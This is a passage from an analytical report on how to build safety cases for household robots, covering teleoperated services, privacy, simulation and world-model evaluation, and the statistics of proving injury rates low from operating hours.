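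Neither Tau nor 1X appears to have published a stopping time. The Gadgeteer reports that anyone present can stop a Tau visit at any point, although the customer loses the $30 unless Tau chooses to refund it. That penalty is a bad idea because it makes a nervous resident hesitate to stop the visit. Tau has also switched off the robot's microphones to protect privacy, so the operator can talk to residents but can't hear them, and won't respond to someone who shouts "stop" from behind the robot. The resident needs a physical button or something equally direct, and a safety case would have to show that a frightened visitor could find it.

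Operators in Tau's service either teleoperate the robot fully or watch continuously while its controller runs, and they choose when to do each. Their choices affect the data as well as the risk. A sensible operator lets the controller vacuum an empty floor and takes over when a child walks in, so a thousand uneventful hours under the controller may include very few near children. If Tau later removes the operators, those hours will be poor evidence of how the controller performs in the situations operators used to handle.

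NEO's arrangement is closest to help on request, with full teleoperation once the operator connects. The owner, rather than the robot, makes the request and may do so hours ahead. This works for chores the owner knows NEO can't do, but not when NEO goes wrong halfway through a task it seemed able to do. If operators can't connect without approval, nobody outside the home is watching at that point, so 1X can't count on both the privacy that the approval step protects and remote supervision.

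All these plans include review afterwards. KTVU reports that Tau's supervisors and support staff can look at footage after a complaint or a safety problem, and that the company keeps a record of each job, including anything that went wrong, for seven years. The footage and records could help engineers find recurring dangerous behavior before it injures anyone, but only if someone notices the near misses in hours of video.

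### The owner at home and the driver of a car

An adult at home is less well placed to supervise a robot than a Tesla customer is to supervise the car's software. A driver sits in front of the controls, faces the way the car is going and can brake in a fraction of a second. Drivers have also passed a test, and they have a strong reason to pay attention because they would be in any crash.

A robot's owner may be upstairs, on the phone or asleep. 1X discourages supervision by advertising that owners can schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home, or relax while the robot works nearby. Someone who pays $20,000 for a robot is unlikely to want to follow it from room to room. Tau does not ask residents to supervise either, only to be home. An adult who is home but not watching can call for help after an accident and perhaps prevent the next one, but will usually be too late to prevent the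 first.

A home robot is easier to supervise than a car in one respect, because a slow robot that is dusting can usually stop safely, whereas a car in fast traffic can't always do so. An owner who does look up therefore has more time than a driver and a simpler decision to make. This advantage disappears when the robot is carrying hot tea or standing over a child. It also requires a control that works immediately. An owner who has to unlock a phone, open an app and wait for a connection can't intervene as quickly as a driver with a foot near the brake.

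The person at greatest risk may also be someone other than the supervisor. Drivers who stop supervising a car can injure themselves as well as pedestrians, but a parent who leaves a toddler alone with a robot in the next room is not exposed to the danger. A firm that wants to count the owner's supervision as a safeguard would have to train owners, check that they stay close and measure how long they take to react in ordinary homes. Until it has done so, its safety case should treat the owner as a member of the public whom the robot might hurt.

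### Privacy and the people who never signed up

Rueben and Smart (2016) anticipated the privacy problem long before these services existed. They pointed out that a robot is more intrusive than a fixed camera because its remote operator can drive it around someone else's space and handle things there.

Tau records the whole visit through cameras on the robot's head and wrists, and also collects depth data and every movement command the operator sends. The company tells customers that it trains its models on this footage, with faces unblurred, and that the recording is one reason for the price. Customers give Tau a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage, which continues even if they close their account. They can ask Tau to delete the video, but the company admits that it can't remove the video's influence from a model already trained on it.

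Tau addresses some of the obvious privacy objections. Its robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer chooses otherwise, and customers can exclude any other room or object. The company promises not to sell personal information, run facial recognition or match faces between visits. Live video goes only to an operator in Tau's building, although some staff and contractors can view stored footage later. The room limits depend on the operator. Tau tells the operator in advance which areas to avoid, but the operator could forget or enter the wrong room by mistake.

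1X offers more control over whether faces are blurred and when an operator can connect. However, blurring makes operation less safe, because the operator can still see where a person is standing but may not be able to tell whether that person has noticed the robot or is in pain. A firm could blur only the stored recordings, which would protect people's privacy from later viewers but not from the operator.

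These measures mostly concern the customer, who had a chance to read the terms, unlike a dinner guest, a babysitter or a neighbour's child. Tau promises not to identify these visitors, which limits what it does with their faces, but they still end up in the training data without having agreed. Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?* argues that makers and users of robots should tell people nearby much more about what the robots collect. In a home, that could mean a light on the robot that shows when it is recording, a notice by the door and a way for visitors to have the robot paused.

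Children need more than a notice because they can't give meaningful consent. Moxie, a talking robot for children, will not start until a parent has given verifiable consent. Moxie's *Children's Privacy Statement* also warns that the robot may record anyone within range, including family members. Parental consent covers the owner's child reasonably well, but not a visiting child. A firm could ask customers to have only their own children and consenting adults present, and its operator could pause the robot if anyone else came in. The firm would then lose some of the unplanned encounters that make home data valuable.

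### Customers as test subjects

If the company needs customers' homes to find out how its robot fails, those customers are taking part in its testing. Ken Goldberg, who favours starting with narrow jobs, told ABC News that it is too early for robots to clean homes. He said he would be very surprised if Tau's robots did anything close to a useful job, since robots still find it hard to pick objects off the floor. Koch replied that vacuuming already works pretty well and that wiping a kitchen counter is "pretty doable". If Goldberg is right, families are accepting a risk for very little cleaning, so the argument that they get a useful service from the start fails.

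Tau's best defence is that it tells customers that a person controls the robot, that their footage trains its AI and that the low price reflects this. Koch says many of the first customers seldom or never used cleaners, so they may be getting help they would not otherwise have paid for. Adults knowingly accept worse deals. But to give informed consent, customers need to know about the danger as well as how their data is used, and they can't weigh the risk of injury when Tau has published neither a stopping time nor an injury record. They also can't accept that risk on behalf of someone else in the home, such as a babysitter.

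Some companies avoid the problem by excluding homes. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) warns that its four-legged robot is not intended for use in homes or near children, except as its documentation allows. That excludes the most vulnerable people from the operating domain, at least on paper. A company that sells robots for housework can't do the same for long, though it could begin with households without small children or frequent visitors. Its robots would still encounter most of the variety in furniture, floors and clutter.

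Public reporting would help more than any change to the terms. KQED describes a proposal to require permits for commercial humanoids in one California county, partly to collect data on fires and other safety problems. The official behind it, Mr Mueller, called such data "like gold to public agencies". Tau already records what goes wrong. If it published the number of falls, breakages and emergency stops per thousand hours, the next thousand households could decide with some idea of the risks.

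## Can simulation and laboratory trials predict behaviour in the field?

In 2021 the roboticist Eric Jang, who later joined 1X, changed his mind about simulation. He had just spent three years on a project that used real robots instead. Real rooms get messy without anyone having to simulate the mess, and researchers who want to test a robot with a new toy can buy one instead of spending weeks modelling it. The project succeeded, but a robot that can attempt hundreds of tasks needs testing on all of them, and his team could not run that many trials.

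The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Suppose the kitchen firm wants to test 20 chores in 50 kitchens, under five kinds of lighting, with four arrangements of the objects, which makes 20 × 50 × 5 × 4 = 20,000 combinations. At three minutes each, trying every combination once takes 1,000 hours, and somebody has to reset the kitchen each time. Ten attempts at each would take one robot about five working years. Once the engineers retrain the controller, the results describe only the previous version.

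Even a single average success rate takes many trials to estimate. If the rate is near 50%, estimating it to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 5,000 trials, and Jang noted that robotics experiments rarely come close to 300. He concluded that developers of general-purpose robots would have to do much of their evaluation offline, and he expected them to combine several imperfect signals with some real tests. Sinha and colleagues argue for offline evaluation on safety grounds, and Jang's argument adds a practical reason. These arguments establish the need for offline tests without showing that the tests work.

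### What simulators get wrong

A physics simulator advances every object's motion by a few milliseconds, looks for objects that now overlap, and pushes them apart. A small error in any of these steps can determine what happens next. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, describe a simulated robot that correctly placed a can in a basket. The simulator then detected an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket's thin wall, although they weren't touching. It removed the overlap in one step, the can shot out at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the robot.

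On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one controller's 44 failures included a false launch of this kind. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to a fixed threshold in PhysX, a widely used physics engine. With a smaller threshold, the controller succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts instead of 89, and the simulated ranking of five controllers followed their ranking on a real robot. Results also differ between engines. When the researchers set the can in its basket in 300 positions with no robot present, PhysX launched it in 91% of them and MuJoCo, a rival engine, in 5%.

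That bug made the robot look worse than it was. Errors that make a robot look better than it is are a bigger problem for a safety case. The same audit also found simulated objects that stuck to an open gripper, which would hide breakages caused by dropping them.

Friction, cloth, liquids and people are hard to simulate for different reasons. Friction depends on both surfaces, and a film of washing-up liquid changes it greatly. Six numbers describe a rigid mug's position and orientation, but a towel bends everywhere, so a simulator has to track many linked points and the contacts between folds. Liquids split, splash and make other things slippery. Simulating people means predicting their decisions as well as their movements. Waymo has the same difficulty with pedestrians, but it can assume that most of them understand the boundary between pavement and road, while a firm making kitchen robots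 can't assume that a toddler understands similar boundaries.

### Ranking controllers and predicting failure rates

Suppose three versions of a controller spill 1%, 2% and 4% of cups in simulation, and 10%, 20% and 40% in real kitchens. A developer could use the simulator to choose the best version, but a safety case that used the 1% figure would understate the spill rate by a factor of ten. Studies of simulators often report how well the simulators rank controllers, which doesn't show whether the simulated failure rates are accurate.

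For *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a digital copy of a cheap robot arm and its table, then ran five controllers on 45 layouts in both simulation and reality, with the same trained weights and matching object positions. The tasks were to put objects in a bin, place one object next to another or between two others, and move an object in a stated direction. Four of the controllers were learned. The fifth was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that wrote code to move the arm and used one of the learned controllers, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

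| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The order is the same in simulation and reality, but simulation overstated success by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 of the 225 pairs of attempts, the controller succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, while the reverse happened in ten. Part of the gap arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of the nine real ones.

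A controller can succeed more often in real trials than in simulation. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the controller π0 stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones, although the correlation between simulated and real results across controllers was 0.88. Controllers may do better in whichever setting they were trained in, simulated or real. Hickok's advice to treat simulated success as an upper bound may therefore be sound for his controllers, which he had trained in the same simulator, but it isn't a general rule. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two controllers in nine combinations of scene and task. The controller that did better in simulation also did better in reality in eight of the nine, but the simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average.

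Simulated rankings are not always reliable either. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five controllers on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 attempts across three existing simulators and 1,115 on a real arm. The tests varied the lighting, the layout, the objects and the wording of the instruction. On a scale where 1 means the same order as in reality and 0 means no relation, the simulators averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. Only the highest scorer, REALM, matched the real arm in that unfamiliar objects reduced performance most and changes in appearance reduced it least. Briefly training the controllers on data from REALM raised its score to 0.88. Some of the disagreement could be chance, because there were only five real attempts for each combination of controller, task and type of change.

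These experiments measured task success. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured safety separately, with rules against actions such as spilling, tipping objects over, colliding with them or doing steps in a dangerous order. In its main simulated tests, between 6% and 21% of successful attempts by trained controllers broke a rule. It then compared three controllers in simulation and on a real arm, across twelve matched combinations of controller, task and conditions, with 30 attempts per combination in each setting. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success and 0.09 for safety violations.

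Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which controller is safer but not how unsafe it is. Even the claim about which is safer seems too strong for their results. The simulated ranking held up for attempts that finished the task without breaking a rule, but a controller can score well on this measure mainly by finishing more often. For violations alone, the order on the real arm matched the simulated order in only two of six cases. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged the real violations while software judged the simulated ones, so a better-matched experiment might find more agreement. Until one does, a developer has little reason to assume that a simulator that predicts task success well will also predict harm.

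### World models as test beds

A world model learns from video how scenes change, so nobody has to write equations for cloth or build a digital copy of every mug. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to a two-armed robot. The model receives the current view from four cameras and the movements the controller has chosen, and generates the images the cameras would record next. The controller responds to those images with further movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

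The researchers compared these predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering five tasks and eight versions of the controller. The model ranked the versions accurately on familiar scenes, though it predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. They also used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the starting image, and recreated the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the best version, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most and soft toys least. It was less useful for choosing between versions when the object was unfamiliar, because all of them did badly.

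The same method can test dangerous scenes without endangering anyone. When the researchers gave the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" in a scene with a person's hand near the block, the simulated robot touched the hand. When it was told to close a laptop with scissors on it, the robot closed it on the scissors. Both behaviours recurred when the team staged the scenes with real props. This is good evidence that a world model can find hazards worth investigating, but it doesn't show how many the model missed. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated videos, and contact with small objects remained difficult to simulate. Eight seconds is also too short for many household accidents, such as a cup left at the edge of a table that falls when someone walks past.

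Several newer studies report the opposite error, too much optimism. World models learn mostly from recordings of robots succeeding, so they tend to predict success. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the real robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the world model's video showed a clean grasp and lift. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared world models with a physics simulator and found that two of the world models exaggerated success most for the weaker controllers, which made good and bad controllers look more alike. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), adding new recordings of failures reduced the optimism by 12.4 percentage points but also made the model more pessimistic about actions that worked.

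The best evidence for world models comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), whose world model was trained on failures as well as successes. The model's predicted success rates for six general-purpose controllers had a correlation of 0.983 with their real success rates over the same 90 sessions. However, the model received each controller's sequence of actions along with the opening image. If those actions came from the real sessions, as the matched design implies, they already included the robot's reactions to what happened, such as a second grab after a miss, which made the outcome easier to predict than that of a trial nobody has run.

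*AnyRank* (2026) reached a less encouraging result with a different world model and controllers from the same public leaderboard. The overall correlation was high, but it depended on one controller that stood apart from the others. Without that controller, the world model ranked the rest poorly. Developers usually need to compare similar controllers, such as last month's version and this month's, which may differ by only a point or two. Twenty held-out evaluations of each controller did no better than the world model, so a short series of laboratory trials can also mislead a developer.

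### Searching for conditions that cause failure

Random tests waste effort on conditions in which the robot nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) concentrates tests on the conditions in between. Simulated robot arms pick up an object and put it down under conditions that vary in eight ways, including the object's weight, size, shape and slipperiness, and the number of obstacles. The search starts with 20,000 attempts spread evenly over the possible conditions, 10,000 with each of two arms. For one arm, software then finds the range of each quantity in which between 30% and 70% of attempts succeeded, and runs another 10,000 attempts within those ranges.

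From the results, Kim derives an equation for the boundary at which the arm succeeds half the time:

μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

Here m is the object's mass in kilograms and μ* is the friction coefficient, which is higher for surfaces that grip better. A half-kilogram object needs a coefficient of about 0.56, and a one-kilogram object about 0.82. The kitchen firm could use a boundary like this to exclude heavy, greasy pans from its operating domain. The search took less than 14 hours on one computer.

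The equation describes the robot's behaviour only roughly. Given a random failed attempt and a random successful one, the fitted risk model assigns the higher risk to the failed one 78% of the time, up from 75% before the additional 10,000 attempts. The search also used a hand-written controller, whose failures probably change more smoothly with weight and friction than a learned controller's do. The 50% boundary is also the wrong one for safety. A firm that can tolerate one scald in 100,000 cups needs to know where failures go from almost never to occasional, which is far inside the region the search treats as safe. The method could find that boundary, but it would need many more attempts.

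Kim also took a version of GR00T that scored 97.65% in one simulator and ran it in 68 industrial scenarios in another, where it never succeeded. He presents this as evidence that a score in one simulator doesn't carry over to another. But the tasks also changed, and all seven learned controllers he tested scored zero, so a general mismatch in the set-up may explain part of the result.

A search for failures can vary the layout of a scene as well as its numerical settings. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses a language model to generate unusual layouts from a description of the robot, its requirements and its surroundings. A second model critiques each layout, a simulator runs the revised version, and the results determine whether the system next tries something similar or something new. Grouping the failures then helps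 engineers identify what triggered them. The paper also cites research in which even a crude simulator exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. A simulator can therefore be useful for finding failures even when it is much too inaccurate to estimate how often they happen. Engineers can check a suspected failure on the real machine, but if a crude simulator finds no failures, they have no specific result to check.

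### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

A firm can correct a simulator's average without fixing the simulator. It runs thousands of simulated trials, chooses a small random sample of the same situations, and repeats those with the real robot. The estimate is

average of all simulated trials + average of (real result − simulated result) over the matched trials

Suppose the robot drops the cup in 4% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 50 matched trials, the real robot drops six cups (12%) and the simulated robot drops three (6%). The difference is 6 percentage points, so the estimated drop rate for the real robot is 4% + 6% = 10%. This is lower than the 12% from the real trials alone because those 50 situations were harder than average in simulation.

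Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, built a method called SureSim on this idea and used it to calculate a range that should contain the true success rate. The gain depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results in the same situation. A high correlation is a stricter requirement than a correct ranking of controllers. In Hickok's tests, simulation ranked all five controllers correctly, but for some of them it predicted the outcome of an individual attempt only 56% of the time.

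If real and simulated results vary by the same amount, and simulation is so cheap that its own sampling error disappears, the simple correction multiplies the variance of a real-only estimate by 2(1 − ρ). At a correlation below 0.5, it makes the estimate worse. A firm can do better by giving the simulated evidence less weight when it is less informative:

real average + β × (average of all simulated trials − average of the matched simulated trials)

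Setting β to 1 gives the simple correction. The best choice of β reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value. If the correlation ρ is 0.8, that factor is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so 50 real trials provide as much information as about 139 (50 / 0.36) would without the correction.

| Correlation | What 50 real trials are worth with the simple correction | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 |
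| 0.5 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.72 | 89 | 104 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 139 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 263 |

In practice, the savings have been smaller than the table suggests. Badithela and colleagues took a controller that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 other objects, most of them toy kitchen items. The correlation was 0.72, and SureSim saved just over 25% of the real trials. The saving was smaller partly because the method produces ranges that remain valid for small samples and doesn't assume that the best weight is known. For a version of π0 that put objects in a box, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about 20%.

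Without the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator showed that one position was harder than the others, but it couldn't predict which attempts would fail in the easier ones. This is a problem for a developer whose robot is nearly ready, because the obvious failures go away as the robot improves, and those that remain may depend on details that the simulator doesn't capture.

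A more serious problem is that the correction can miss rare hazards that the simulator leaves out. Suppose steam from a kettle fogs the robot's camera once in 2,000 chores, and the robot then puts a hot pan down on someone's hand. If the simulator has no steam, none of the 10,000 simulated trials contains the accident. A random sample of 50 real chores has only about a 2.5% chance of including any steam. If it includes none, the hazard affects neither the simulated average nor the correction, so the final estimate is the same as if the hazard didn't exist. More simulation only makes that estimate look more precise. If the sample does include the steam, one accident in 50 trials suggests a rate 40 times too high. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but a firm that runs it once will get one of these two wrong estimates.

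The calculation also assumes that the firm chose the matched situations at random from the operating domain. Fifty trials in the firm's own test kitchen can therefore correct the simulator only for that kitchen. Laboratory trials use real friction, cloth and water, so these need no modelling, but the staff choose the objects, keep the floor dry and know what the robot is about to do. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes a similar correction for combining results from different test platforms, so a firm could in principle correct the results of cheap laboratory trials with a smaller number of trials in homes.

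### When simulation counts as safety evidence

The evidence that a developer needs depends on what the safety case uses the simulator for.

| Use of the simulator | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Finding dangerous behaviour | The behaviour also occurs on the real robot, or engineers have a good reason to dismiss it |
| Choosing between two versions | Simulated and real trials agree about which version causes less harm, including when the versions are close |
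| Estimating how often harm occurs | Matched real trials, chosen at random from the operating domain, give a corrected estimate and a range of uncertainty for that harm |

For the last two uses, the developer has to compare harm itself. Task success is not an adequate substitute, given the results in *ManiGuard*. The developer also needs to count how often the robot did enough that it could have caused harm. Before Peng and colleagues trained the controllers for their tasks, 78% to 83% of attempts looked safe, but in at least half of those the robot never touched any of the relevant objects.

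Agreement measured with one robot, controller and set of tasks may not hold for another. When engineers retrain the controller or add a chore, they should repeat at least some of the matched trials. They should not use those trials to tune the simulator, since a simulator adjusted until it reproduces 50 results will agree with them. An audit like the one by Zhou and colleagues can catch impossible physics, but not a hazard that nobody put into the simulator. The developer therefore needs a list of hazards that records how well the simulator represents each one, if at all. Steam would be listed as absent, and the developer would have to test it in the laboratory, exclude it from the operating domain or limit the harm another way.

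Under these conditions, a test-first developer can find many failures, reject bad versions and estimate how often the robot drops cups in rented homes. Producing matched trials that include residents will be much harder, because the developer would also have to show that trials with actors and dolls predict what happens with real families.

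## How much operating experience shows that harm is rare?

A firm can put robots in real homes and count the injuries instead of predicting how the robots will behave around families. This needs no simulator, and it covers things engineers forgot to model, such as toddlers, dogs or wet floors. But serious injuries should be rare, so a few months without one are only weak evidence that the robots are safe.

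### The rule of three

Suppose a robot injures people at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one injury makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability of no injuries in N hours is then e^(−λN). This falls to 5% when λN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the firm sees no injuries in N hours, its 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

λ ≈ 3 / N

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug researchers use it routinely. If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial has a seizure, the drug could still cause seizures in one of 500 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the use of the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

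The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/N, the firm would get a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the robot has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how safe the robot was likely to be before the test. The count of injuries also has to be complete. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. A firm that hears about injuries only when customers complain will record too many clean months.

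Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

| What the developer wants to show with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
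|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after no events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit, because the developer has to observe enough deaths, about 96 to estimate the rate to within 20%. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive the distances required before release. Waymo has since driven 271 million miles without a human driver, but reached that total almost six years after opening its service to the public. Liu and colleagues still consider plain mileage testing impractical, even in simulation. They make dangerous events more common in simulated traffic and correct the crash rate afterwards,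 which takes fewer miles, but the estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### A thousand kitchen robots

Suppose the kitchen firm has 1,000 robots that each run four hours a day, for a total of 1.46 million hours a year. To show that they cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours, the firm needs 3 million injury-free hours, which takes about two years. At a rate of one per million hours, a single household would expect a serious injury every 685 years, but a million households would have about 1,460 a year.

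A robot that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true rate is one injury per 3 million hours, a third of the limit, it has only a 37% chance of operating for 3 million hours without an injury. At one injury per 10 million hours, the chance is 74%. Each injury increases the hours the firm needs to support the same limit.

| Serious injuries observed | Hours needed | Time with 1,000 robots |
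|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 3.2 years |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 4.3 years |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 5.3 years |

The firm should choose the length of the test in advance. If it keeps extending the test until the robot passes, a robot that exceeds the limit has more than a 5% chance of passing. Milder harm is much easier to bound. After eight days without a minor injury, the fleet could support a limit of one minor injury per 10,000 hours.

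These figures assume that the robot doesn't change, but few firms would go two years without updating its controller. If the firm updates it monthly and doesn't count hours from earlier versions, each version logs about 122,000 hours. An injury-free month then supports an upper bound of one serious injury per 41,000 hours, or one per household every 28 years. To test each version fully within its month, the firm would need about 25,000 robots, so 25,000 households would be using each version before the firm knew whether it was safe enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that frequent software updates may make this kind of testing infeasible for cars.

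The calculation also counts every hour as independent evidence. A robot that spends a year in one kitchen encounters the same table and the same toddler every day, and all 1,000 robots share any flaw in their controller. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test results may depend on one another, a run without failures can justify less confidence than a run with a few failures. A run without failures may only mean that the tests repeated the same easy conditions.

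### Confidence before deployment

Some industries have long had safety targets that no test could confirm. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the example of airliners in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). The probability of a catastrophic failure should be at most one in a billion per flight hour. Confirming this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, so for design faults Western regulators accept evidence of good engineering practice instead. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for good practice and for independent checks that include statistical testing.

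A robot firm also has evidence from before deployment, such as force measurements and laboratory trials. Bayesian methods can combine it with operating hours, but they need a prior, which states how likely each possible injury rate was before the robots entered homes. Few engineers could defend a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for little more than θ, the probability that the true rate is at or below an ambitious goal, ε. They then assume the worst about the rest. With no injuries so far, the worst case puts all the remaining doubt just above the firm's limit, p, because a robot that barely breaks the limit is the hardest to tell from one that meets it. After N clean hours, the probability that the robot meets the limit is at least

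θe^(−εN) / [θe^(−εN) + (1 − θ)e^(−pN)]

In the car example, the limit is the human death rate and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. Applying the same ratios to the kitchen fleet gives the hours in this table.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Death-free miles for cars | Injury-free hours for robots | Time with 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior (rule of three) | 275 million | 3.0 million | 2.1 years |
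| 90% | 69 million | 0.75 million | 6 months |
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 million | 3.6 years |

The 18 months that the firm saves in the second row depend entirely on the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a figure on how similar systems, verified in similar ways, performed over long operation. General-purpose home robots have no such history. Even established fields get such figures badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues cite the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

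### Expanding the fleet in stages

Bishop and colleagues ask how much longer a fleet can operate after a period without a mishap, with 95% confidence that none will occur. This is a more modest question than what the long-run mishap rate is. In the simplest version of their method, the answer depends on the prior probability that the system has no design fault that could ever cause a mishap.

| Prior probability of no such fault | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | For 1,000 robots after one clean year |
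|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 | 15 days |
| 50% | 0.2 | 10 weeks |
| 82% | 1 | 1 year |
| 92% | 5 | 5 years |

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If the firm adds robots at a constant rate from the start, the fleet will run k times its past operating hours in √(k + 1) − 1 times the past calendar time. After the first year, an allowance of five times the past operating hours would therefore last less than 18 months, instead of the five years it would last with a fleet of constant size.

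Bishop and colleagues think the method suits machines such as a self-moving crane in a factory, where the task is limited and the surroundings are protected. They don't expect anyone to have much prior confidence that a car ordinary people can take anywhere is completely free of faults. A general-purpose robot in a home is closer to the car, so this calculation favours the restricted-site route.

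*SCSC Talk* (2022), on bootstrapping safety assurance, objects that using early mishap-free testing to justify further testing exposes the public to undue risk, and makes the same objection to phased releases of updates. It proposes building up the safety case in stages instead. The staged calculation makes the risk explicit, but only the prior supports the claim that the robot is safe in the first households. The risk also accumulates, so ten stages with a 5% chance of a mishap in each have about a 40% chance of at least one.

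### Evidence from earlier versions, other homes and other tasks

A firm could reduce the test driving each update requires by showing that the new controller is probably no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a new version of a car must drive after the old version has completed its 69 million death-free miles. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the strong prior was about the old version, and only a fairly weak comparison supports the new one.

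For the kitchen fleet, the equivalent figures are zero, about 210,000 and about 1.9 million hours. If the firm updates the controller monthly, each version runs for only 122,000 hours. Even with 99% confidence in each update, the firm would replace each version before having enough evidence that it met the limit.

That confidence is hard to justify anyway. A falling failure rate isn't enough, because a single update can make the robot more dangerous even if the overall trend is improving. Zhao and colleagues suggest intensive simulation before each release, libraries of past failures that every version must pass, and restrictions on what retraining can change. Evidence about unchanged hardware carries over more easily. If the motors are the same, last year's measurements of how hard the arm can push still apply. The count of how often the controller swung the arm towards someone's face may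 not apply once the software has changed.

Moving an unchanged robot to different homes raises a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. Adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, which gives an assessor 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

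This reasoning could help a firm move from homes with toddlers to homes without them. Firms will more often want to move from homes without toddlers to homes with them, and then they have no reason to believe the new setting is at least as safe. The same problem arises with new tasks, since a million hours of folding towels provides almost no evidence about how safely a robot carries tea.

*CUBICS* (2026) describes a Bayesian method that keeps the evidence from each situation separate. If children are in the room for 5% of the kitchen fleet's hours, for example, a year without a serious injury includes 73,000 hours near children. By the rule of three, those hours support an upper bound of one serious injury per 24,000 hours near children, while the pooled record supports one per 487,000 hours.

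### Near misses

Near misses happen more often than injuries, so a firm can measure their rate sooner. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) shows how to convert one rate into the other for a robot that predicts where a person's body could be in the next moment. A wrong prediction is harmless unless the robot then touches the person, so

dangerous failures per hour = wrong predictions per hour × share of them that lead to dangerous contact

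The researchers estimate the share by replaying each wrong prediction at random positions around the robot.

Suppose the kitchen robot comes dangerously close to someone without detecting them 200 times per million hours, and one in 500 of these approaches causes a serious injury. The serious injury rate is then 0.4 per million hours, which is within the limit. In one year the fleet would record about 290 of these approaches, enough to measure their frequency to within about 12%, but probably no more than one serious injury.

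The weak point in this estimate is the share of close approaches that cause an injury. If the share is one in 50, the rate is four injuries per million hours, which exceeds the limit. The firm can't observe the share directly without waiting for injuries, and replaying the approaches in simulation requires assumptions about where people stand and how they move. An update that makes the arm faster could also raise the share without changing the number of close approaches. Near misses are therefore most useful for finding and fixing faults early. They can support a claim about injuries only if the firm has separate evidence for the share that cause them.

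### Hours under teleoperation

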